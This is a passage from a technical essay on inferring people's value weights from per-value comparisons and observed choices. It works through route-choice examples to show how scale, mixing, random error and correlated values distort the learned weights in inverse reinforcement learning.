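In the route example, the highway's true lead on sustainability is 0.8. Judges with a β of 1 would prefer it 69% of the time. Judges who have to guess fuel use from the traffic might have a β of 0.5, so they would prefer the highway only 60% of the time, and the learner would find a lead of 0.4. If the same judges can read travel times off a clock, and so have a β of 1 when comparing them, the result is the halved grounding in the table. Giving the judges a fuel gauge would make the sustainability function steeper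 and reduce the driver's inferred sustainability weight from 1/2 to 1/3, although the driver has not changed.

It is an open question how large such differences are for values. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that evaluators differed sixfold in how sharply their choices responded to a given difference, but this is only a hint because they weren't judging values. If one panel judged efficiency, another judged sustainability, and the panels differed sixfold, an agent with equal weights would appear to have weights of about 0.86 and 0.14. More labels of the same kind would not correct this, because their probabilities depend only on the product of attention and true difference.

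The factor may also vary from pair to pair within a single value, and then the distortion is no longer a uniform stretch. Xing constructs a case with three items in which the majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted scores put a worse item above a better one. Economists face a related problem when they model consumer choice. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* warn that ignoring differences in the scaling of utility distorts the coefficients, and they extend the model to let the amount of noise vary across people and options.

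When the labels are perfectly consistent, even this indirect information about distance disappears, and the scale depends on what stops the learner from spreading the scores apart. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. It proposes adding a regularisation penalty to the loss to limit the growth of the gaps between scores.

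The penalty sets the scale of each learned function, as an example with one pair of routes and a label of 1 shows. If the loss includes a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the winner's lead, it is lowest at a lead of about 1.6, whatever the true lead is. With a penalty ten times weaker, it is lowest at about 3.4. The stronger penalty would give the city route a lead of 1.6 on efficiency, where the true lead is 0.3, and the highway a lead of 1.6 on sustainability, where the true lead is 0.8. Dividing each of the driver's weights by the factor by which each lead was stretched, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1, gives 0.43 for efficiency and 0.57 for sustainability, so the driver who counts efficiency double seems to care more about sustainability. More comparisons can improve the shape of each function, but the penalty still determines its overall scale.

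The 2025 paper on societies, which uses data on Swiss train travellers, comes close to this situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the per-value labels by rule, so the quicker of two trips counted as more time-efficient whether it saved a minute or an hour. Their networks keep all scores below zero but set no lower limit. The learned groundings reached a coherence of 1.0 on every value, which confirms the rankings but does not measure the scale. The travellers' overall choices also influenced the grounding, and may have supplied some of the missing information. The researchers list the difficulty of interpreting the learned functions as a limitation.

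### A constant for every step

The constants in Proposition 2 are harmless because they apply to whole trajectories. A constant error at every step can matter because it adds up with the length of the trip.

Suppose the city route has two stretches of road, the highway has five, and the learned efficiency function is 0.1 too low on each stretch. The efficiency scores become −2.0 and −2.6. With efficiency counting double, the totals are −6.0 for the city route and −6.4 for the highway, so the city route wrongly scores higher. Changing the weights cannot fix this in general, because the error depends on the number of stretches, which need not be related to either value.

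Roadworld trips differ in length because they can end early, when the driver reaches the destination. For Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a network that computes a weighted sum of the features with no constant term, which rules out this error. This works because a stretch of road with no fuel consumption, discomfort or travel time should score zero. Other values may not have a natural zero.

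### Importance depends on the range

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, faced this problem long before anyone tried to learn values from data. In their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa warned against reading the weights in such sums as measures of importance. An attribute that matters a great deal in general can deserve a small weight in a particular decision if the options hardly differ on it.

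Decision analysts usually normalise each attribute to the best and worst outcomes in the decision at hand, as Fischer (1995) explains in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Other things being equal, an attribute with a wider range must then get a larger weight. This follows from the formula above, because dividing a score by its range r makes bᵢ equal to 1/r, so the new weight is proportional to wᵢ times r. The two routes differ by 0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability. Multiplying these ranges by the original weights of two and one gives 0.6 and 0.8, which become weights of 0.43 and 0.57 when scaled to sum to one. The penalised learner produced the same weights because it had given both values the same range.

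The efficiency weight is 0.67 when one unit of time cost is compared with one unit of fuel cost, and 0.43 when the whole difference in time between these two routes is compared with the whole difference in fuel. Neither set of weights is therefore the driver's "real" one.

People don't account well for attribute ranges when they state their own weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found that subjects adjusted their judgements less than the theory requires. The bias was smaller with a regression procedure than with a method that asks directly for ratios of importance. In Fischer's two experiments, direct importance ratings did not change with the range at all.

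Such ratings can be defended. Two experiments by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind when they rate importance, and see no reason to change their answer after a rather artificial change in the options. This seems reasonable, since someone who says that safety matters more than price is presumably thinking of normal differences in both. But a modeller would still need to know which range the person had in mind, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. It would therefore be hard to justify putting a statement such as "efficiency is twice as important to me" straight into a learned grounding.

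In swing weighting, the question itself includes each attribute's range. The analyst describes an imaginary option that is worst on every attribute and asks which attribute the person would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the others against it. Our driver would start from a route as slow as the highway and as wasteful as the city route. He would improve fuel consumption first, giving it 100 points, and give the time saving 75. Dividing each by the total of 175 again gives weights of 0.57 for fuel and 0.43 for time.

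### Ways to fix the scale

One remedy is to limit every alignment function's outputs to the same interval, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did in Firefighters, where they knew the true range. They credit the limit with recovering the rewards in their original ranges, but by Proposition 1 the exact labels would have determined the stretch without it. With win-or-lose labels, a limit stops the scores from growing forever but doesn't make every function use the same share of the interval. Even if it did, the common scale would be a convention, because the difference between worst and best would count as one unit on every value, whether it was trivial or enormous.

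Dividing by the worst case has a similar weakness. In Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each cost by the highest path cost for the same value. For the driver's two routes, that means dividing time by 2.1 and fuel by 2.0, which gives an efficiency weight of 0.68. Adding a jammed back street with a time cost of 2.1 and a fuel cost of 8 raises the fuel divisor to 8 and lowers the efficiency weight to 0.34, even though nobody would take that street.

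The division also didn't make the values vary equally among sensible routes in Roadworld. Across the ten simulated drivers, the average comfort score of a trip ranged from about −10.2 to −7.2, while the average efficiency score ranged from −5.3 to −4.7. At equal weights, comfort could therefore influence a choice about five times as much as efficiency.

Quantified labels don't depend on the worst route, but they are still fragile where preferences are strong. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), the data give a probability of 0.99, and a model learns either 0.9999 or 0.9801. The corresponding leads are 9.2 and 3.9, so a change of about 0.02 in a probability can more than double a stretch. Response times might help, since Xing found that they carry information about the size of a difference, which single labels lack.

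Even if judges are perfectly consistent, per-value comparisons can't put the values on a common scale, because they never compare one value with another. When one judge gives 0.69 for sustainability and another gives 0.69 for efficiency, the learner treats the two differences as equally large, but only by convention. This convention was correct in the simulations because the labels came from scores that already shared a scale. With people, something outside the per-value comparisons has to connect the values.

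In a direct trade-off question, the modeller asks the driver how much extra fuel cost he would accept to save one unit of time cost. Suppose he answers two units. Under the true grounding, this answer implies weights of two to one. Under the halved grounding, two units of fuel cost change the sustainability score by only one, so the same answer implies equal weights. Both models still contain the same exchange rate, so a modeller who reports that rate in minutes and litres avoids the problem of scale.

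This is easiest when the values depend on things people can measure. Professionalism in Firefighters has no natural unit, so the modeller would have to find two concrete courses of action that the agent considers equally good and choose weights that give them equal totals. Asking people to make such comparisons also takes up their time, and each answer covers only the part of the scale that the question was about. A driver might give up two units of fuel to save the first unit of time but much less fuel to save the tenth. A weighted sum can represent this only if the alignment functions have the right shape.

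## Stage two: inferring an agent's weights from its choices

Suppose the grounding is exactly right, including its scale, and only the agent's weights are unknown. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate the weights with a procedure that starts from a guess, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, compares this with the real agent's behaviour, and corrects the guess. Even with a correct grounding, the procedure can reproduce the agent's behaviour perfectly and still get the weights wrong.

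### Adjusting the weights until the behaviour matches

The procedure, Algorithm 2 in the 2026 article by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, adapts a method from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The original method trains a neural network to turn features into rewards, whereas Algorithm 2 adjusts only one weight per value. It needs a record of the agent's behaviour and a model of how the environment responds to each action.

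1. Choose starting weights between 0 and 1.
2. Count how often the agent takes each action a in each state s. This is μ(s, a).
3. Combine the value rewards into a single reward for each step, w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a).
4. Compute the noisy-optimal policy for that reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a noisy-optimal policy favours better actions without always taking the best one.
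5. Compute how often this policy would take each action in each state. This is μ̂(s, a).
6. Adjust the weights according to the differences between μ̂ and μ, and go back to step 3.

Step 4 works backwards from the end of the task. For each action, the learner adds the immediate reward to the expected future reward, and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that total. Step 5 works forwards, following these probabilities through the environment and adding up the visits.

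The adjustment to the weight of value i in step 6 is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η Σ (μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)) Rᵢ(s, a),

where η is a small step size and the sum runs over all states and actions. Visits multiplied by rewards add up to alignment, so the sum is the learned policy's average alignment with value i minus the agent's. If the agent scores higher on efficiency than the learned policy does, the efficiency weight goes up.

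The two routes illustrate one round of this. Suppose the driver, who gives efficiency a weight of 2/3, chooses noisily in the way the learner assumes. His weighted total is 0.067 higher for the highway than for the city route, so he takes the highway on 51.7% of trips. The learner starts from equal weights, under which the highway leads by 0.25, and predicts 56.2%, so the learned policy takes the highway 4.5 percentage points too often. Since the highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, the sum in the formula is about −0.014 for efficiency and +0.036 for sustainability. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.514 and 0.464, or 0.526 and 0.474 after rescaling to a sum of one. Further rounds bring the efficiency weight to 2/3, where the predicted share matches the driver's 51.7%.

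At that point the sum in the formula, which is the gradient, is zero for both values, so the learned policy and the agent have the same average alignment with each value. They may still make different choices, because different trips can have the same average scores. The weights may also be wrong, because other weights may produce a zero gradient too.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the task as finding the most random policy that matches the agent's average scores. The reason to use such a noisy policy is that it adds as little as possible to what the data show. *Inferring agent objectives at different scales of a complex adaptive system* (2017) notes that the problem is also convex when each action has only one possible outcome, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. But several different weightings may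 be equally good.

The amount of noise in the policy also affects the inferred weights. Suppose a driver takes the highway every time. If the weights have to sum to one, the noisy policy can give the highway a probability of at most 0.69, which it reaches when efficiency has no weight. The learner would keep lowering the efficiency weight to get closer to 100%, and would end up describing a consistent driver as one who cares only about sustainability. To avoid this, a modeller can estimate the agent's consistency as a separate number, or assume that the agent always takes the best option.

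### Learning from pairs of options

When the data consist of choices between two options, the learner doesn't have to simulate any behaviour. It can put the weighted totals into the Bradley-Terry model. For each value, let dᵢ be the chosen option's alignment minus the rejected option's. The predicted probability of the choice is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ))).

This is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs are the differences in alignment, its coefficients are the weights, and it has no constant term. The learner changes each weight in proportion to the sum of (1 − p)dᵢ over the choices. When the driver chooses the highway, the differences are −0.3 for efficiency and 0.8 for sustainability, so each highway trip pushes the efficiency weight down and the sustainability weight up. City trips do the opposite. With only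 two routes, these effects cancel out at the same weights that Algorithm 2 finds.

The 2025 paper on societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses this model for overall choices, although it trains the grounding at the same time. To keep the weights positive and summing to one, it computes them from unrestricted numbers ω₁ to ωₘ, as wᵢ = exp(ωᵢ) / (exp(ω₁) + … + exp(ωₘ)). A weight can therefore approach zero but never reach it. Fixing the sum also fixes how consistent the agent's choices should be for a given grounding, whereas the coefficients in an ordinary logistic regression can have any total. Coefficients of 4 and 2 describe the same priorities as 2/3 and 1/3, but a driver with the larger coefficients would take the highway 60% of the time instead of 52%. A modeller could therefore fit the coefficients freely, use their total as the measure of the agent's consistency, and divide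 by it to get the weights.

The pairwise method needs no model of the environment, and it can use comparisons between two options that the agent would reject if it had a better one. Algorithm 2 compares the agent's behaviour with everything else the agent could have done. This makes each observed trajectory more informative, provided the agent knew about and considered the alternatives.

Weights that predict pairwise choices well may still produce the wrong behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* warns of this for sequential tasks, where an agent that maximises the learned reward may seek out trajectories unlike any in the comparisons. It proposes that the learner generate trajectories from its current policies and ask the agents to compare those too.

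### Exact weights in Firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 with the true grounding in both of their simulated environments. In Firefighters, they created six agents whose weights for professionalism and proximity ran from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. The algorithm recovered all six pairs of weights to three decimal places. It did almost as well with the learned grounding.

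This is a good result, but the conditions were ideal. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the simulated firefighters' noisy behaviour with the same procedure that the learner uses in step 4, so the learner's assumptions about noise were exactly right. No one could expect that with people.

The visit counts were also exact, as if the agent had been observed forever. The algorithm as written counts visits in a set of observed trajectories, but in the experiments Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues knew each agent's policy and calculated μ from it directly, as the learner does for μ̂ in step 5.

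A finite sample makes the inferred weight imprecise. In the driver example, chance alone typically shifts the observed share of highway trips by about 5 percentage points over 100 trips, which shifts the inferred efficiency weight by about 0.18. Someone who observed 100 trips could easily report 0.5 or 0.85 instead of 0.67.

A firefighter makes up to 50 decisions per trajectory, so each trajectory gives the learner more information, but the learner still couldn't estimate the weights to three decimal places. Average professionalism rises only from 4.26 to 4.89 as its weight goes from 0 to 1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 trajectories from each agent's policy, and the samples' average professionalism varied by about 0.04 between runs. An estimate of the weight based on professionalism alone would therefore typically be off by about 0.07.

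### Perfect behaviour and wrong weights in Roadworld

The ten simulated drivers in Roadworld always take the route with the highest weighted total. With Algorithm 2, the difference in visit counts between the drivers and the learned policies fell to zero in every repetition, whether the algorithm used the true grounding or the learned one. The learned policies therefore chose the same routes to the destination as the drivers from every starting point, apart from ties.

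The table lists six of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column gives the share of preferences that the learned model predicted correctly over 1,000 random pairs of trajectories.

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
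| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability at all and cares about efficiency twice as much as comfort. According to the learned weights, he has some concern for sustainability and values efficiency only slightly more than comfort.

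This happens because very different weights lead to the same routes, not because the grounding was learned. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues print only the weights from runs with the learned grounding, but in Roadworld that grounding was almost identical to the true one, and they found that it added no imprecision in any of their experiments.

The averages for two of the simulated drivers show this. Trips by the driver with true weights (0, 0.33, 0.67) have average alignments of −6.798 with sustainability, −8.991 with comfort and −4.819 with efficiency. For the driver who weights all three values equally, the averages are −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819. Their trips are practically indistinguishable, even though the first driver gives sustainability no weight and the second gives it a third.

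Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain this by the correlation between fuel use and travel time. Faster roads tend to use less fuel, so a route that is good for efficiency is usually good for sustainability too, and a higher weight on one can make up for a lower weight on the other. The fixed costs per unit of length support this only in part. Counting each of the six road types once, fuel and time have a correlation of only about 0.3, but comfort cost has a correlation of about −0.6 with each of them. So drivers most often have to choose between fast, uncomfortable roads and slow, comfortable ones. Their choices show how much comfort matters compared with the other two values together, but much less about how those two compare with each other. This fits the results, in which the learned comfort weight was within 0.025 of the true one for nine of the ten drivers, while the efficiency weight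 was off by as much as 0.22.

Correlation is only part of the explanation, because the Roadworld drivers also never make mistakes. If they sometimes did, how often they made each choice would show how close the alternatives were, as it did for the driver who took the highway on 51.7% of trips. Exact frequencies would then determine the weights unless two values were perfectly correlated. With a finite number of noisy choices, though, correlation makes the estimated weights less precise. In an ordinary regression with two inputs, for example, a correlation of 0.9 between them makes the standard errors about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation.

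### The region of weights that fit

If an agent always takes the best option, its choices can rule out some weights. The driver who prefers the highway to the city route must have an efficiency weight below 0.73. Suppose a back road opens that scores −2.5 on efficiency and −0.9 on sustainability, and he still takes the highway. The highway is 0.4 better on efficiency and 0.3 worse on sustainability, so his efficiency weight must also be above 0.43, which puts it between 0.43 and 0.73. If the back road had been worse than the highway on both values, his choice would not have ruled out any weights.

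With more values, each choice restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a straight boundary. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a policy's behavioural equivalence class as the set of reward functions under which the policy is optimal, and computes it as the intersection of such half-spaces.

A small example with three values shows how correlation affects this region. A main road is better than a lane by 0.4 on sustainability and 0.5 on efficiency but worse by 0.55 on comfort, and the driver takes the main road. When the main road is instead worse by 1.2 on comfort, with the other differences unchanged, he takes the lane. Each mark in the diagram is a possible set of weights, with efficiency getting the remaining weight after the other two. The marks "o" and "#" fit both choices, and dots do not.

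```
comfort
weight
 0.6     .   .   .   .   .
 0.5     .   .   .   .   .   .
 0.4     #   #   o   o   o   o   o
 0.3     #   #   o   o   o   o   o   o
 0.2     .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
 0.1     .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

         0  0.1 0.2 0.3 0.4 0.5 0.6 0.7 0.8 0.9
                  sustainability weight
```

The two choices limit the comfort weight to a narrow range but allow any split of the remaining weight between sustainability and efficiency. The true weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), the learned weights (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) and equal weights are all consistent with both choices. More choices between fast roads and comfortable lanes would narrow the range for comfort but would hardly limit how the remaining weight is split.

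To shorten it, the modeller needs a choice in which sustainability and efficiency conflict. The original city route and highway would provide one if they were equally comfortable. A driver with the true weights would take the city route, which is 0.3 better on efficiency and 0.8 worse on sustainability. Only the weights marked "#" also fit this choice. It rules out equal weights but not the learned weights, which make efficiency about three times as important as sustainability. To rule those out, the modeller would need a choice in which the faster route's disadvantage on sustainability was more than about three times its advantage on efficiency.

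A learner that searches for a matching deterministic policy does not distinguish between points in the region. Once its weights produce the right routes, the visit counts agree, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing, so the final weights depend on the starting weights. Averaging over many runs doesn't solve the problem, because the average of several points in the region is another point in the region.

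### When the ambiguity matters

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this kind of ambiguity as what remains even with unlimited data from a given source. It also points out that finding an optimal policy requires only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. By that standard, the Roadworld weights are good enough for a navigation system that recommends routes to the same destination on the same roads.

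Problems begin when someone uses the weights for another purpose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that earlier researchers ran into trouble when they transferred a learned reward function to a new environment. For example, a city might introduce a slow route that uses very little fuel. The learned weights in the first row of the table imply that, with comfort unchanged, the driver would take this route whenever the gain in sustainability was more than three times the loss in efficiency, but the real driver would never take it.

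The 95.0% accuracy for this driver is an early sign of the problem. The random pairs include many trips he would never take, and his actual routes give little evidence about which of two bad trips he considers worse. But 95% is still high for weights this far from the truth, and a modeller who looked only at predictive accuracy would probably not doubt them.

One solution is to observe the agent in different environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and selects sets of environments that rule out different possibilities. In Roadworld, new destinations or road closures might rule out more possibilities if they forced drivers to choose between saving time and saving fuel. The same paper finds that comparisons narrow the possibilities furthest when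 data are unlimited, while demonstrations achieve more per query when the number of queries is limited. This suggests observing ordinary trips first, then asking a few direct questions about the trade-offs those trips don't reveal.

A modeller can also report the whole region instead of one point in it. After two choices by the driver in the diagram, the modeller would report that comfort has a weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 and that how the remaining weight is divided is unknown.

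### Choices made for other reasons

Algorithm 2 assumes that values drive every choice, so it adjusts the weights even when the driver chose a route because of an errand, out of habit or because he had never heard of the other one. A few such trips can change the inferred weights a lot. Suppose the noisy driver has to stop in the city centre on one trip in ten, so he takes the city route on those trips whatever his values. His share of highway trips falls from 51.7% to 46.5%, and the inferred efficiency weight rises from 0.67 to 0.85. With an errand on every fifth trip, the share drops to 41.3%, which is lower than any allowed weights can explain. The learner would then set the efficiency weight to 1, which would mean that he doesn't care about sustainability at all.

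Errands are easier to notice if the driver otherwise always takes the best route. If he then takes the highway on some days and the city route on others, the only weights that fit both choices make the two routes exactly equal, so a modeller could suspect that something else affects his choices. But if he had an errand on every trip, his choices would be consistent and would give the modeller no reason to suspect this.

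The data on Swiss train travellers show how hard it can be to separate values from circumstances. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sorted the travellers into three groups by their choices, without using the recorded purpose of each trip. In the group with the highest weight on time, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. Business travellers may care more about time than other travellers. They may also have had meetings to attend and employers who paid for the tickets, in which case the same people might choose differently on holiday. To find out, a modeller would have to observe the same travellers on trips with different purposes.

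## How errors in the grounding change the inferred weights

In the second stage, the learner treats the grounding as correct and looks for weights that reproduce the agent's choices. If the grounding contains an error, the inferred weights compensate for it as far as possible. The predictions may therefore stay accurate even though the weights no longer describe the agent's priorities.

Multiplying all of a value's scores by a constant divides its inferred weight by that constant, as with the halved grounding. The effects are more complicated when a score partly measures another value, contains random error or is wrong only in some places, or when a value is missing.

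### Scores that partly measure another value

Suppose a modeller trained the sustainability function on trips where the faster road usually also used less fuel, so the function learned to partly reward speed. Its score is 0.8 times the true sustainability score plus 0.2 times the true efficiency score. The efficiency function is correct.

| Route | Efficiency | True sustainability | Learned sustainability |
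|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.96 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.38 |

The highway still scores higher on sustainability, so the per-value comparison is correct. But the driver's true weights, 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability, now give totals of −1.853 for the city route and −1.860 for the highway, which wrongly rank the city route above the highway. The sustainability score partly measures efficiency, so the total counts efficiency too heavily. To reproduce the driver's choices, the learner has to lower the efficiency weight.

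Let E and S be a route's true scores and v the weights on the learned scores. The learned total is

v₁E + v₂(0.2E + 0.8S) = (v₁ + 0.2v₂)E + 0.8v₂S.

This equals the true total for every route if 0.8v₂ is the true sustainability weight, 0.333, and v₁ + 0.2v₂ is the true efficiency weight, 0.667. So v₂ is 0.333 divided by 0.8, or 0.417, and v₁ is 0.667 minus 0.083, or 0.583. With these weights, the totals are −1.867 and −1.800, the same as under the true grounding. The modeller would predict every choice correctly but report that efficiency matters 1.4 times as much to the driver as sustainability, when it matters twice as much.

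The same calculation works for any number of values. Let M be a matrix with one row per learned score, listing how much of each true score it contains. In the example, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8). The learned scores are then M times the true scores, and the learned total is v·(MA) = (Mᵀv)·A, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. For this to equal w·A, the weights must be

v = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w.

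A scale error is the special case in which M is diagonal. If the rows of M don't each sum to one, the modeller has to rescale v so that the weights sum to one.

For some agents, the formula gives weights that the model doesn't allow. A driver with true weights of 0.1 for efficiency and 0.9 for sustainability would need −0.125 and 1.125. The learned sustainability score already gives efficiency a fifth of the total, which is more than this driver does, and only a negative weight could remove the excess. The best allowed weights are 0 and 1. The modeller would then report that the driver doesn't care about efficiency, while the model's predictions would give efficiency twice its true influence. The same happens to every driver whose true efficiency weight is below 0.2. If many agents end up with a weight of exactly zero on the same value, a modeller should consider whether another value's score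 already contains it.

Correcting the weights requires knowing how each score mixes the two values. If each score contained a fifth of the other value, the driver's inferred weights would be 0.778 and 0.222, so his priorities would look more extreme than they are. If the judges instead wrongly believed that fast roads waste fuel, and the learned sustainability score were 1.2S − 0.2E, his inferred weights would be 0.722 and 0.278. With that score, a driver who didn't care about efficiency would appear to give it a weight of 0.167.

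A mixing error can also change which agent has the higher ratio between two weights, whereas a scale error multiplies that ratio by the same factor for every agent and so preserves their order. For example, suppose one driver has weights of 0.30 for efficiency, 0.20 for comfort and 0.50 for sustainability, and another has 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The first driver counts efficiency 1.5 times as heavily as comfort, and the second 1.25 times. If the sustainability score is actually four-fifths sustainability and one-fifth efficiency, each driver's inferred efficiency weight falls in proportion to their sustainability weight, to 0.175 for the first and 0.475 for the second. Their comfort weights don't change, so the ratios become 0.88 and 1.19, and the second driver now seems to favour efficiency over comfort more than the first does.

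Mixing can arise even when the judges make no mistakes, if the comparisons aren't labeled by value. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) examines how far preferences can reveal several objectives at once. In a simulated grid test with two objectives, the learned rewards matched the true ones apart from added constants and the order of the objectives. With three objectives, they matched only up to a rotation, so each learned reward could be a blend of the true ones. For example, rotating two of three scores by 30 degrees could turn equal weights into about 0.50, 0.13 and 0.37. Per-value comparisons avoid this ambiguity because each is labeled with its value, provided the judges consider only that value.

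For two objectives, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* also proves that, under certain conditions, trying every weighting of the learned rewards produces the same set of optimal policies as trying every weighting of the true ones. The mixed sustainability score has no such guarantee. Efficiency would have an effective weight of at least 0.2 whatever weights a route planner's user chose, so the planner could never fully serve someone who cared only about fuel.

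### Random error in the scores

A grounding learned from limited data will also contain random errors. Suppose the learned difference in sustainability between two options equals the true difference plus a random error unrelated to anything else. The effect on the weights is easiest to see in a linear regression, where the learner predicts how strongly the agent prefers one option from the learned differences on each value. Actual choices are yes-or-no, so this is only an approximation.

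For example, an agent might weight efficiency and sustainability equally, at 0.5 each. The true differences on each value have a variance of 1, and the error in the sustainability score has a variance of 0.25. If the two values are uncorrelated, the sustainability coefficient shrinks to 0.5 divided by 1.25, or 0.4, while the efficiency coefficient stays at 0.5. The sustainability coefficient shrinks because a fifth of the variation in the learned score is error unrelated to the agent's choices, so a one-point difference in that score predicts a smaller change in those choices than a one-point difference in the true score would. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.556 for efficiency and 0.444 for sustainability.

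Correlation between the values makes the distortion worse. With true weights w₁ and w₂, a correlation of ρ and an error variance of σ² in the score for the second value, the coefficients are

v₁ = w₁ + ρw₂σ² / (1 − ρ² + σ²)

v₂ = w₂(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + σ²).

1 − ρ² is the fraction of the variation in sustainability that efficiency doesn't predict. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.36, so an error variance of 0.25 is large by comparison. The coefficients on efficiency and sustainability become 0.664 and 0.295, or 0.692 and 0.308 when rescaled to sum to 1. An agent with equal priorities therefore seems to care more than twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

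This happens because efficient options are usually sustainable too. The accurate efficiency score therefore carries information about sustainability that the inaccurate sustainability score misses, and the regression attributes some of sustainability's influence to efficiency. If the values usually conflict instead, with a correlation of −0.8, both coefficients shrink by similar amounts and the weights stay close to equal, at 0.53 and 0.47.

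This result is worrying for real projects because time and money are much easier to measure than comfort, fairness and professionalism. When a hard-to-measure value tends to occur alongside an easy-to-measure one, people will appear to care more about the easy-to-measure value than they do.

Observing more choices doesn't help, because the errors are in the scores. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive a related result for a learner that cannot observe the state of its environment directly. Their learner estimates the state using an imperfect model, calculates each trajectory's features from these estimates, and then uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn how much each feature contributes to the reward. Their bound on the final error has three parts:

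- a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows
- an error from the imperfect model, which more comparisons don't reduce
- a bias from the regularisation they add to keep the estimates stable when some features are nearly redundant.

Errors in the estimated state can also accumulate along a trajectory. Zolnouri and Cayci bound this accumulation using a number α, which must be below one and is smaller when the influence of earlier states fades faster. When α is 0.9, their bound on the expected error can reach ten times the contribution of a single step.

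Learned alignment scores play much the same role in the second stage as these estimated features. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is. But it suggests that, past a certain point, a modeller should spend money on better per-value judgements instead of more observations of behaviour.

Random error in the learned score is fairly harmless when it comes only from omitting a factor unrelated to the other variables. Suppose that sustainability depends on fuel consumption and street noise, but the modeller recorded only fuel consumption. If street noise is unrelated to fuel consumption and efficiency, the learned score omits part of the true score but adds nothing false. The coefficients in the linear regression are still correct on average, and the omission only makes the agent look less consistent. If street noise is related to efficiency, the efficiency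 coefficient will include some of its influence.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the damage

A modeller might judge a grounding by the share of per-value comparisons it reproduces. The table shows the effect of the errors above on the driver whose true efficiency weight is 0.667. It assumes that differences between options are normally distributed with a variance of 1 on each value, and that the values are uncorrelated except in the last row.

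| Sustainability score | Sustainability comparisons reproduced | Inferred efficiency weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.667 |
| Halved | 100% | 0.500 |
| One-fifth efficiency | 92% | 0.583 |
| Random error, variance 0.25 | 85% | 0.714 |
| Same random error, values correlated at 0.8 | 85% | 0.798 |

The halved score passes the test perfectly but changes the weight more than any other error here. The two rows with random error have the same accuracy, but the weight changes almost three times as much when the values are correlated.

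Correlation also makes mixing harder to notice. With a correlation of 0.8, the score that is one-fifth efficiency reproduces 96% of the sustainability comparisons instead of 92%, but the inferred weight is just as wrong. A learner is also most likely to confuse two values when they usually go together in its training data.

The driver's overall choices don't reveal these errors either, because the learner can predict all of them with either the halved score or the mixed score once it has adjusted the weights. Perfect representativeness therefore doesn't rule out a scale error or a mixing error.

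### A missing value

If the grounding leaves out a value that affects the agent's choices, the learner attributes that value's influence to the remaining values to the extent that they are correlated with it. If they are uncorrelated, the agent looks less consistent, but in the linear approximation the ratios between the other weights don't change.

In Roadworld, fast roads tend to be uncomfortable. Suppose differences in efficiency and sustainability have a correlation of 0.3, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with differences in comfort. These are roughly the correlations among the six road types. A driver gives efficiency a weight of 0.4, sustainability 0.2 and comfort 0.4, but the modeller has left out comfort.

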